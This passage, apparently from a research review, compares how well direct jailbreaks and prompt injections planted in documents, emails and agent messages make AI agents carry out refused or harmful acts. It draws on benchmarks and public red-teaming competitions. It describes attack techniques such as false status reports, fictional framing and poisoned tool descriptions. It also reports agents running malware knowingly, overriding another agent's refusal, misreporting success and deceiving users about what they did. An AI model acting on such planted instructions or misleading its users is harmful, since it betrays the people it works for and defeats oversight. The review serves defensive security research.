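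Two other differences may have contributed to the gap. Kumar and colleagues adapted the wording for the browser, so a request for a chatbot to outline a plan might become a request for the agent to send the plan to somebody, and they filled in details that the chat version left open. The agents also had up to ten steps per task. In some of the printed logs, the agent refuses several times in a row and then takes the harmful step. If GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of complying at each of ten steps, it would comply at least once in 72% of tasks. Real steps aren't independent, and this calculation would not fit every model, but some of the gap could come from the number of steps rather than a weaker tendency to refuse.

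*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a second test of the same kind, with more tools and fewer websites. It has 110 basic tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and each needs several calls to made-up tools. The user always asks directly. Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the plain requests, GPT-4o 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85%. A direct jailbreak written for chatbots and lightly adapted for agents cut GPT-4o's refusals to 14% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 17%. The jailbreak didn't make the agents less capable. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with a harmful task, it did about as well as on a harmless task on the same topic.

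For four models, Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote similar requests that a chatbot could answer without tools. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

| Model | Plain request, agent | Plain request, chat | Direct jailbreak, agent | Direct jailbreak, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
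| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

Chatbots refused more often than agents in seven of the eight comparisons. For plain requests, the differences are modest and may rest on few tasks. The paper mentions 76 tasks, but every percentage is a multiple of one forty-fourth, which suggests that the results cover only 44. If so, the seven-point difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is three tasks. The differences under the jailbreak are much larger, except for Haiku, which refused more often as an agent. A jailbreak that fails in chat can evidently work on an agent built on the same model.

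Both studies used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the gap between chat and agent was 62 percentage points in BrowserART and 23 in AgentHarm. The difference must therefore come from the tasks, the scoring and the program around the model, so no single number describes how much being an agent weakens a model's refusals.

These models are now old. The most careful repeat is the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues described earlier, which used AgentHarm's requests without changing their wording. Refusal rates fell by a median of 28 percentage points between plain chat and full tool use. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from almost 100% to 79%, and the rate for Qwen3-32B fell from 97% to 30%.

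Rodríguez and colleagues disagree with Kumar and colleagues about the effect of tools alone. They found that just showing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points. The two studies tested mostly different models, and Kumar and colleagues mainly used large commercial ones, whose developers may have included tool use in their refusal training. Andriushchenko and colleagues got a result in between when they tested a setting, offered by some developers, that lets the operator require the model to call a tool. It reduced Claude 3 Haiku's refusals from 84% to 63% but left Claude 3 Opus's almost unchanged.

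Gupta and colleagues also repeated their comparison of chat and tools after adding pressure or jailbreak-style framing to the tool prompts. Among requests that a model had refused in chat, the framing raised the share that led to unsafe tool calls from 52% to 66% in Qwen3-14B and from 29% to 35% in Mistral-7B. It made no difference in two other models and slightly lowered the share in Gemma 3. Giving these models tools therefore weakened their refusals more than this framing did.

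In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira gave the models tools in every run, so their result can't be used to measure the gap between chatbot and agent. The paper often appears alongside these studies, and Gupta and colleagues wrongly describe it as posing each request once in plain chat and once with tools.

Coding agents show a similar effect to browser agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites a 2025 study in which Saha and colleagues found that wrapping a model in a coding agent raised the success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 1.6 on average. In all these experiments, the harmful request came from the user. An embedded request to BrowserART's GPT-4o agent would therefore have to succeed more than 74% of the time, not 12%, to work better than a direct request from the user.

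### One text, three routes

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) kept the attack text the same and changed how it reached the agent. They tested 18 models that were current in July 2025, as agents with access to a command line, and tried to make them install malware on the computer they were running on. In the first set-up, the user's message contained the attack. In the second, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent found the attack in a document it retrieved while looking for an answer. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the instruction to a second agent, which had access to the command line.

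The attack compromised 17 of the 18 models through the user's message (94.4%), 15 through a retrieved document (83.3%) and all 18 through another agent. These percentages are shares of models, not of attempts. Lupinacci and colleagues wrote six versions of the attack, ran each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. With 18 independent tries, an attack that works 10% of the time has an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. One that works 20% of the time has a 98% chance, so it would get almost the same score as an attack that works nearly every time.

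Only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, gave different results for the two routes. On both, the jailbreak worked in the user's message and failed in the document. On Llama 4, it failed in both places. This suggests that the user's message is the more effective route, but if neither route had an advantage, two differences would still point the same way half the time. The experiment is better evidence that both routes work on most models, given a few tries, than that one works better.

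The study's baseline is a direct jailbreak, because the attack text included a message meant to persuade the model. Models ought to refuse to run malware, so this looks like an act they would refuse, but the main comparison has no plain request to confirm that. Five of the models that installed the malware recognised the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway, which is a clear failure to refuse. The other twelve gave no sign of noticing and may have seen nothing to object to.

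The attack through a second agent attracted the most attention, because Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people. All 18 models ran the malware when another agent told them to, without any persuasion. But 17 of them had also run it for a user, so only Llama 4 accepted from an agent what it had refused from a person. The test also changed more than the sender, because the second agent's only job was to carry out instructions and return the output, and it never saw the document the instruction came from. A person who gave that agent the same bare command might have succeeded too, and researchers would need to test this to separate trust in other agents from obedience in a narrow role.

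Success rates don't capture how hard the document attacks were for users to notice. Every agent compromised through a document still answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

### A planted message that beats the plain request

The strongest evidence that embedding matters comes from Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They tested three frameworks in which several agents divide up a task, usually with one agent, the orchestrator, deciding which of the others acts next. The attacker wanted the system to run a program that would give an outsider control of the user's computer. In one framework, AutoGen, they tested three of the available ways to coordinate agents. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though another framework, Crew AI, worked only with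 the OpenAI models.

The table compares a direct request from the user with two kinds of planted text. "Ordinary embedded instructions" are prompt injections of types already published at the time. "False status information" is text that looks like the system's own report on its progress. Each figure is the share of runs in which the harmful program executed.

| Framework | Direct request | Ordinary embedded instructions | False status information |
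|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen (Magentic-One) | 26% | 0% | 58% |
| AutoGen (Selector) | 1% | not given | 64% |
| AutoGen (Round Robin) | 6% | 1% | 58% |
| Crew AI | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 50% | 0% | 45% |

The averages in the last column are the paper's own. Some don't match its figures for individual models, whose simple averages range from about 49% to 77%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the main result. Ordinary embedded instructions almost never worked, even where half of the direct requests did. False status information worked about half the time or more, and more often than the direct request in four of the five set-ups.

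The averages combine models that behaved very differently, however. When the user asked directly, GPT-4o refused in 72% of runs and never ran the program, while GPT-4o-mini refused in 86% and ran it in 6%. (A run could also end with neither a refusal nor a success, for example because of an error.) The two Gemini models never refused, and ran the program in about 40% of runs. They account for 61 of the 67 direct successes in the whole study.

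Embedding made a large difference for the OpenAI models. GPT-4o ran the program in 0% of runs when asked directly, but in 58–90%, depending on the framework, when the request was embedded with false status information. Triedman and colleagues also show the same models refusing the same act when their user asks for it, a control that many studies lack. Running the program is therefore a refused act in the sense used here, and the result is one of the few clear demonstrations that planted text can get an agent to do something it refuses to do for its user.

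Gemini models showed little refusal to overcome, and direct requests worked better on them than false status information did. In MetaGPT, false status information worked in 14% of runs with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Direct requests in that framework succeeded half the time overall. Since Gemini models produced nearly all of the direct successes, they must have complied with well over half of the direct requests they received there.

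The study can't show that embedding by itself caused the high success rates, because the requests differed in disguise as well as route. The direct request asked openly for something plainly unsafe, while the embedded false status information made the same act look like a routine step. A user might have got the same result by typing something equally misleading, but the experiment didn't test this. Ordinary embedded instructions also came from a web page or file and achieved next to nothing, which suggests that embedding alone was not the cause.

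The route may still have helped the attack in a way that a user's message could not. In these systems, one agent reads the web page and reports to the orchestrator, which acts on the report. The orchestrator therefore receives the attacker's text from another agent in the system instead of directly from an unknown web page. Triedman and colleagues compare this to laundering and describe it as an instance of the confused deputy problem.

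Agents also sometimes overrode refusals or failed to pass them on. In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to produce the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that the program was dangerous, and another agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, an agent noted in its output that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator. Such a system can do harm even when some of its agents refuse correctly, and testing a single agent would not reveal this.

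Even the successful attack depended heavily on how it was delivered. Its average success rate ranged from 3% to 77% across other kinds of file and page. MetaGPT ran the program in 45% of runs when the attack began on a web page and in 3% when it came from a file already on the computer. Results vary so much within the embedded route that neither it nor the direct route is generally more effective.

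### Both routes on models of 2026

For newer models, the closest thing to a comparison by both routes is *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested phone notifications. DTap imitates more than 50 services, including email, payment and chat programs, in 14 fields of work. An automated attacker looked for ways to reach thousands of malicious goals. The resulting fixed test set has 1,998 indirect attacks, in which the user is innocent, and 1,878 direct ones, in which the user is the attacker. DTap determines whether an attack succeeded by checking the final state of the simulated services, for instance whether the money was sent.

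The table gives the share of test cases in which the attacker reached the goal.

| Agent program and model | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
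| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |

Direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones in seven of the eight set-ups, by between 2 and 18 percentage points. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest success rate of the eight for indirect attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that Gemini agents resist openly malicious prompts better because they follow instructions less closely, but Gemini 3 Pro's rate for direct attacks was the fourth highest.

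As a direct-jailbreak baseline, Chen and colleagues also gave the agents the malicious goals as plain requests, and the agents refused almost all of them. Most of the successful embedded attacks therefore got agents to do things they refused when asked directly, to the extent that the baseline covered the goals in both sets. The result also suggests that agents running on recent models are much harder to misuse by simply asking than the GPT-4o agent in BrowserART was, though the two studies used different tasks.

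In DTap, plain requests almost never worked, indirect attacks worked in 18–56% of cases, and direct jailbreaks worked in 27–60%. Planting the attack therefore looks much more effective than making a plain request, but usually somewhat less effective than a jailbreak typed by the user.

The gap between the last two is hard to interpret. The direct and indirect sets contain different tasks, so one set may be easier. Some direct attacks also use planted content, because the malicious user may tamper with the agent's surroundings. The indirect set includes not only text in emails and web pages but also attacks hidden in tool descriptions and in "skills", packages of instructions that people install to teach an agent a procedure. Those attacks consistently succeeded more often than ones placed in the content the agent works on. The rate for emails, pages and documents alone should therefore be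 lower than the table's middle column, which would widen the gap in favour of direct attacks.

Each attack Chen and colleagues chose had already succeeded against a different agent, usually one running on GPT-5.1, within ten rounds of improvement. The table therefore measures how well attacks that worked on one agent carry over to others. Perhaps direct jailbreaks carry over better because they depend less on the details of a particular program. An attacker who developed the text against each agent separately could get a different ranking. The selection may also explain why GPT-5.2, a close relative of GPT-5.1, did worse than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

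GPT-5.2 ran in two agent programs. Direct attacks led by 12 points in OpenAI's program and by only 3 in OpenClaw. The model and the attacks were the same, so the program around the model accounts for most of the 12-point lead.

The near-tie for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also does not hold in every field. Direct attacks succeeded more often in eight of the 14 fields and indirect attacks in the other six. In medical services, direct attacks succeeded 75% of the time and indirect ones 52%. In customer relationship management, indirect attacks did better, at 41% to 17%. In research tasks, the most one-sided field, direct attacks beat indirect ones in every set-up, and no agent followed more than about 17% of the indirect ones.

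Chen and colleagues report that robustness also varied with the kind of harm. The agents were fairly robust against producing sexual content or helping with weapons, but much weaker when the harm depended on where information went or who had authorised a step. Chatbot training concentrates on the first sort of harm. A model can recognise a request for help with a weapon from its wording, but whether a file may go to a certain address depends on facts elsewhere in the mailbox. An attacker can supply some of those facts by email. This may help explain why indirect attacks did relatively well in fields such as customer relationship management, though Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation.

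### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Triedman and colleagues compared embedding with a plain direct request, which the OpenAI models rarely carried out, so an embedded attack could do better by working even occasionally. The studies by Lupinacci and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used a direct jailbreak that already worked on many models, which left an embedded attack little room to do better.

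A fair test of whether the route matters would run four conditions on the same agent: a plain request from the user, the same request in a document, a jailbreak from the user, and the same jailbreak in a document. Comparing the two plain requests shows whether the agent complies more readily with instructions it reads in a document than with instructions from its user. If the jailbreak works better in a document than when the user types it, the route adds to its effect. Comparing only the user's plain request with the embedded jailbreak can't separate the effect of the route from the effect of the jailbreak, and Triedman and colleagues' main comparison has roughly this problem.

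The ordinary embedded instructions in that study come closest to testing embedding without a special disguise. They succeeded 0–1% of the time, compared with 0–50% for the direct request, so embedding alone didn't raise the success rate and sometimes lowered it a great deal. However, these were standard injections tested on 2024 models, and an attacker who spent longer refining the injections might have done better.

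Terminology also complicates these comparisons. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models, Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish jailbreaks from injections by their aims, as Hofer and colleagues do, but they also count attacks that the user types as "direct" injections. Under these definitions, a comparison between "jailbreaks" and "injections" compares attacks with different aims, which may arrive by the same route. Comparing "direct" with "indirect" injections does change the route, but both are only diversions unless the goals are ones that the model refuses. Rababah and colleagues also propose sorting a model's responses into five classes, where most studies use two. More classes would help here because a run that ends in an error, as many of GPT-4o's did in Triedman and colleagues' tests, is neither a success for the attacker nor a refusal.

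Scoring rules also distort the comparison. BrowserART counts an attempt at the harmful task, while AgentHarm gives partial credit for completed steps and reports refusals separately. DTap counts a goal only when the attacker has fully achieved it. If an agent started a harmful task and gave up halfway, BrowserART would count it as harmful behaviour, AgentHarm would give it a partial score and DTap would record a failed attack. A strict count lowers the success rate of indirect attacks more, because the agent has to come across the text and often has to finish the user's task as well. Lupinacci and colleagues avoided part of this problem by placing the attack where the agent was likely to retrieve it. This makes the document route look more effective than it would be for an attacker who can only hope that the agent opens the right file.

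All of these experiments look for a particular harmful act or answer. None measures whether planted text makes an agent less likely to refuse later, unrelated harmful requests. To test that, researchers would have to wait until the agent has read the document and finished its work, have the user make a harmful request that the document never mentioned, and compare the answer with one from an agent that read a clean copy.

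## Public attack competitions

The experiments above used attacks that researchers wrote or generated themselves. In a public competition, the organisers set up agents, announce what counts as a successful attack and pay the people who achieve one. Hundreds of outsiders then look for weaknesses and find attacks that a small team would miss. But participants decide which agents to attack and when to give up, so the success rate partly reflects their choices. The security firm Gray Swan has held two large competitions on agents, one with both direct and indirect attacks and one with indirect attacks only.

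### A month of attacks on 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which Gray Swan held with the UK government's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names and paid out $171,800. They wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules from the operator and a goal for the attacker. In one, the attacker had to get a medical clerk's agent to reveal another patient's records.

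Computer programs, language models or both judged the attempts. Participants could appeal, and staff at the UK institute decided the final appeals. Zou and colleagues later found that some attempts had passed the automatic judges on a technicality. For example, one scenario required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, and a participant won by convincing it that the price was legal. The published success rates are therefore probably a little too high.

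The table gives attack success rates by goal and route.

| Attacker's goal | Indirect | Direct | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Confidentiality breach | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Conflicting objectives | no attacks | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| All goals | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. This seems to contradict DTap, the 2026 comparison in which direct attacks did better in seven of eight set-ups. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the attackers' goals.

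### Different goals on each route

Gray Swan (2025) reports that the organisers split the target behaviours between direct and indirect attacks. Zou and colleagues write that they encouraged participants to try both in every scenario, but each of the five sample scenarios they print is labelled either direct or indirect. The table's direct and indirect columns therefore compare different tasks.

The difference matters most for prohibited actions, where the gap between direct and indirect attacks is widest. In the direct sample, the attacker had to make a marketing agent send spam for a cryptocurrency scam, although the operator's rules forbade both spam and scams. In the indirect sample, planted text had to make a calendar assistant delete all of its user's events for the year. The assistant's instructions allowed it to delete events whenever its user asked, so it only had to mistake the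 planted text for its user's wishes.

Deleting the events is therefore a diversion. If the other scenarios resemble these two, the 36.8% mainly measures how often diversions succeed, and the 4.2% is closer to a success rate for jailbreaks.

The prohibited content category comes closest to a comparison of direct and indirect jailbreaks. It includes malicious code and scams, which models learn to refuse no matter who asks, and an attacker can request them directly or indirectly. Indirect attacks in this category succeeded about 3.3 times as often as direct ones, the smallest ratio of the three categories with both kinds of attack. This would be expected if differences in the attackers' goals account for much of the overall gap between indirect and direct attacks.

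Even this category mixes embedded jailbreaks with attacks that only break an operator's rule, and the published table doesn't separate the two within the 15.9%. The category's sample indirect attack is a job application with planted text meant to make a hiring agent give the applicant at least 8 out of 10. That breaks the operator's rules, but safety training doesn't teach models to refuse to give generous scores. Gray Swan's summary describes the category as getting an agent to give information it shouldn't, such as doing all of someone's homework.

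Conflicting objectives was the only category without indirect attacks, and its direct attacks had an above-average success rate. Leaving it out would lower the overall success rate for direct attacks and slightly widen the gap, so it can't explain why indirect attacks succeeded more often.

Participants' choices also affect the rates. The main leaderboard counted unique successes, and the top five participants tied at 924. Since 924 is 44 times 21, each of them had probably succeeded in all 44 scenarios on 21 models, so experts with a month to work could evidently succeed by either route. Repeating a success did not improve a participant's rank on that leaderboard, so people had a reason to leave easy targets after a few attempts and keep trying hard ones. The success rate per attempt therefore depends heavily on how long they persisted with the hard targets.

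The competition is good evidence that agents of early 2025 were easy to divert with planted text. Because the organisers didn't test the same harmful request both planted in content and asked directly, the results are weak evidence that planting a given request makes it more likely to work.

### Attacks the user must not notice

The second competition was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, but the rates for individual models exclude four used only in a pilot.

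In every scenario, a user gave an agent an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled one piece of the content that the agent read. The attacker's goal was always related to the task. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and the planted text had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In another, the user asked for a five-star review, and the planted text had to make the agent post a one-star review instead.

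Agents will do many of these things if a user asks, so much of this competition also measured diversion. A few goals, such as adding a backdoor to a program, are closer to something a model might refuse. But nobody tested the same requests directly, so the results can't show whether planting them made agents more likely to comply.

Unlike other competitions, this one required the agent's final answer to hide the attack in most scenarios. Users often read only that answer, and Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that they can't protect themselves from an attack they can't see. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful act, and a language model then judged the final answer. The answer could not mention the planted text or show suspicion, and in some scenarios it also had to give a false explanation. Seven of the 41 scenarios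 used only the program's check.

This competition requires the agent to mislead its user, which makes it more relevant to safety training than its harmful acts alone suggest. A user might ask an agent to post a one-star review, but a user who asked for five stars doesn't want the agent to post one and say it posted five. The competition doesn't show whether a model that lies in this way has overcome a reluctance to deceive or is simply following all the planted instructions.

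The rule also lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful act in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final answer, giving the overall rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful acts passed that check, so it must have carried out the act in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times its published rate. In the other cases, the harm was done but the answer revealed some sign of it, which helps the user only if the damage is reversible.

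Attackers had advantages they would rarely have outside a competition. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. They could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. The organisers asked developers to switch off any filters around the models, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

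For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, but that goes too far because a more skilled or persistent attacker might do better. They found no sign that attackers were running out of ideas, since successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the rates mostly describe what a few dozen people could do in three weeks.

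Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5, the strongest model, at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), even though 99.5% of attempts against it failed. They successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

The attack success rate was 4.8% for agents that called tools such as a mailbox, 3.1% for agents that operated a graphical interface and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on records of real coding sessions, looked more like the models' safety training data. If so, the less realistic scenarios may exaggerate how vulnerable agents are in actual use.

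### How attacks carried over to other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran these attacks on all 13 models and two others, leaving out the graphical scenarios for models that can't process images. Attacks that had worked on resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks collected against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. Attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

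Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks on well-trained models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. The scenarios may instead explain why these attacks transfer well to other models. All 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 came from the minority of scenarios where any attack on it had succeeded. If those scenarios were easy to attack on every model, attacks from them would transfer well even if the texts were unremarkable. Comparing attacks from the same scenarios would help separate the two explanations. Participants could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

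The 2025 competition produced a similar pattern, and Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou puts the share of attacks that work on another model at 15–50%. An operator therefore can't assume its agent is safe just because an attacker doesn't know which model it uses.

An attack that worked once often failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated it on the same model. Repeats were fairly reliable on the Claude and GPT models, but even there the team reports only that at least half worked again. Each attack ran once per model during the competition, so some recorded successes were lucky and some failures would have succeeded on another try.

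Some attack texts worked in other scenarios and on other models with very few changes. One participant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks, using a form of fictional framing, that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 such classes. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning was the most successful, working in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' results, but the advantage is small. Most of the other classes had success rates between 3% and 4%, and a typical attempt belonged to about four classes. The class of an attack is therefore a weak predictor of its success.

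The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped design the analysis and published its own interpretation of the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* mainly reports that participants successfully attacked every model, that robustness differed sharply between models, and that more capable models were not uniformly more robust. Dziemian and colleagues' data support the last point only loosely. Across all models, the correlation between capability and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant, but within the Claude 4.5 family the more capable models were harder to attack.

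CAISI also sees competitions as a remedy for fixed lists of test attacks that become outdated, because participants keep inventing new ones. It mentions separate tests in which planted text got DeepSeek models to send phishing emails and run malware. Those goals resemble the goals of embedded jailbreaks more than most of the Arena's did, although CAISI doesn't report in its summary whether the models refused such requests from a user.

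### No measured fall from 27.1%

The two competitions counted attempts differently, which is the main reason their results don't show that indirect attacks became far less successful within a year. The success rate was 27.1% in the earlier competition and between 0.5% and 8.5% in the later one.

The 27.1% comes from a table with an overall rate of 12.7%. But Gray Swan's summary of the same competition lists 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5%, with rates for individual models ranging from 1.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The table probably leaves out many of the chats, perhaps because they were never submitted for judging. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack without submitting it, and the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

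| Competition | Successes per chat | Higher rate, smaller or unclear denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, direct and indirect attacks | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| 2026, indirect attacks only | 3.2% | 12.8% |

The Arena's rates of 0.5–8.5% are per chat. If converting to a per-chat rate reduces the 2025 figure for indirect attacks in the same proportion as the overall figure, it falls from 27.1% to about 7%. That is still higher than the 3.2% of 2026, but the requirement to hide the attack could explain the difference. For the models whose figures Dziemian and colleagues discuss, between about a quarter and a half of the harmful acts also passed the check on the final answer. Without that check, the 2026 average might have been between 6% and 13%. By this very rough estimate, the apparent fall could come entirely from how the organisers counted.

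The scenarios and participants also changed between the competitions, and none of the models that Gray Swan named in 2025 took part in 2026. A single model's attack success rate can vary widely with the choice of attacks alone. Against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of live attempts succeeded, as did 2.5% of the 2,679 selected attacks. With another set of strong attacks from Gray Swan, the success rate was 4.7% for a single attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

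Running the same attacks on an older and a newer model gives better evidence of progress. Of the 2,679 selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because participants had developed 344 of the attacks against it. But even if all 344 worked again, the success rate of the remaining attacks on that model would be about 37%. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly more resistant to these attacks, although people targeting it directly might have found others that worked.

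### Benchmarks and later rounds

Both competitions produced collections of attacks that developers can run on new models. For the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, Zou and colleagues took up to five successful attacks for each combination of scenario and model from the 2025 competition and kept only those that passed a stricter judge. They ran the resulting 4,700 direct and indirect attacks on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20–60% of scenarios. With ten, the rate was close to 100% for most models.

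High rates are unsurprising on a test of attacks that had already worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also vulnerable, which is more informative because neither model had been in the competition.

ART soon became too easy for some models. Anthropic stopped reporting it in 2026 because its Claude models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. The models had learned to resist the attacks of early 2025 but would not necessarily resist new ones. The sponsoring developers had received the competition's full set of attacks, and training a model on such data can raise its score without making it much harder to attack in other ways.

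After the 2026 competition, the UK institute and CAISI received all the data, while each participating developer received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The public received the scenarios, the judging system and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model. Withholding the other attacks keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but it prevents most outside researchers from checking the results attack by attack.

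Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. Anthropic now uses a benchmark from the first quarter of 2026, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had carried over well between models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm to the user, such as leaked data, destroyed files or unintended payments.

Comparisons between developers on this benchmark need some care. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include them. Anthropic also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable, because that model was one of the targets when participants developed the attacks.

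Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the Arena in April, June, July and August 2026, and describes a three-week public contest in which people planted instructions for agents running in the same programs customers use. That should remove one difference between competition and practice, since the Arena's organisers had partly written the agents' conversations in advance.

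*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, October 2026) reported $300,000 in prize money for new ways to jailbreak models from leading companies. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a separate competition in which 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant protected by various defences.

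## Benchmarks and developers' tests of current models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers can run on each new model. This makes models easier to compare than in a competition, where participants choose their own targets, but it also lets developers train their models to do well on it. Some developers publish results from tests with planted instructions when they release a model, along with how often it refuses harmful requests from its user.

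### A task, a planted instruction and two checks

In a typical test case, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the benchmark's makers plant an instruction in something the agent has to read to complete it. In an example from Hofer and colleagues, the user asks who else is invited to an event, and the calendar contains an instruction to email a stranger a friendly greeting. One check tests whether the agent sent the email, and another tests whether it answered the user. The second check is needed because an agent that did nothing would pass the first.

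Zhan and colleagues published one of the first of these benchmarks, InjecAgent, in 2024. It has 1,054 test cases, and its tool results are prepared in advance, so the agent's actions have no effect. An agent running on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 24% of cases, and almost twice as often when the researchers added a standard text to reinforce the instruction.

AgentDojo, from the same year, is closer to real use because the agent works with mock mailboxes and bank accounts that change when it acts. It has more than 900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The planted text appears where a stranger's words normally would, such as the body of an email. A program checks the accounts afterward to see, for example, whether money has moved. This check is more reliable than having a language model judge the agent's answer, because an agent can claim to have sent an email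 it never sent. In the original tests, attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases.

WASP (2025), a benchmark by researchers at Meta, tests agents on imitation websites and measures separately how often they begin to follow planted instructions and how often they complete the attacker's goal. Agents began to follow the instructions in up to 86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but completed the goal in no more than 17%. The researchers called this "security by incompetence", since many agents failed before they could complete the attack. Completion rates alone would have made these agents look fairly safe, and would have made a more capable model look much worse even if it began to follow planted instructions equally often.

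Some of the agents that started but didn't finish may have refused partway through. The two counts don't distinguish late refusals from failed attempts. This distinction matters a lot for embedded jailbreaks because an agent that gives up when it can't find a button will succeed once it gets better at finding them.

These early scores describe models that developers have long since replaced, but the benchmarks' designs and choice of goals are still in use. InjecAgent's planted instructions are meant to harm the user or steal the user's data, some of WASP's call for changes to the user's own projects, and AgentDojo's are tasks that agents will do on request. A user is entitled to order most of these actions, so the benchmarks mainly measure whether planted instructions can divert an agent from the user's task.

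### Reused attacks and new ones

A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, showed in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. CAISI reran AgentDojo's tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time.

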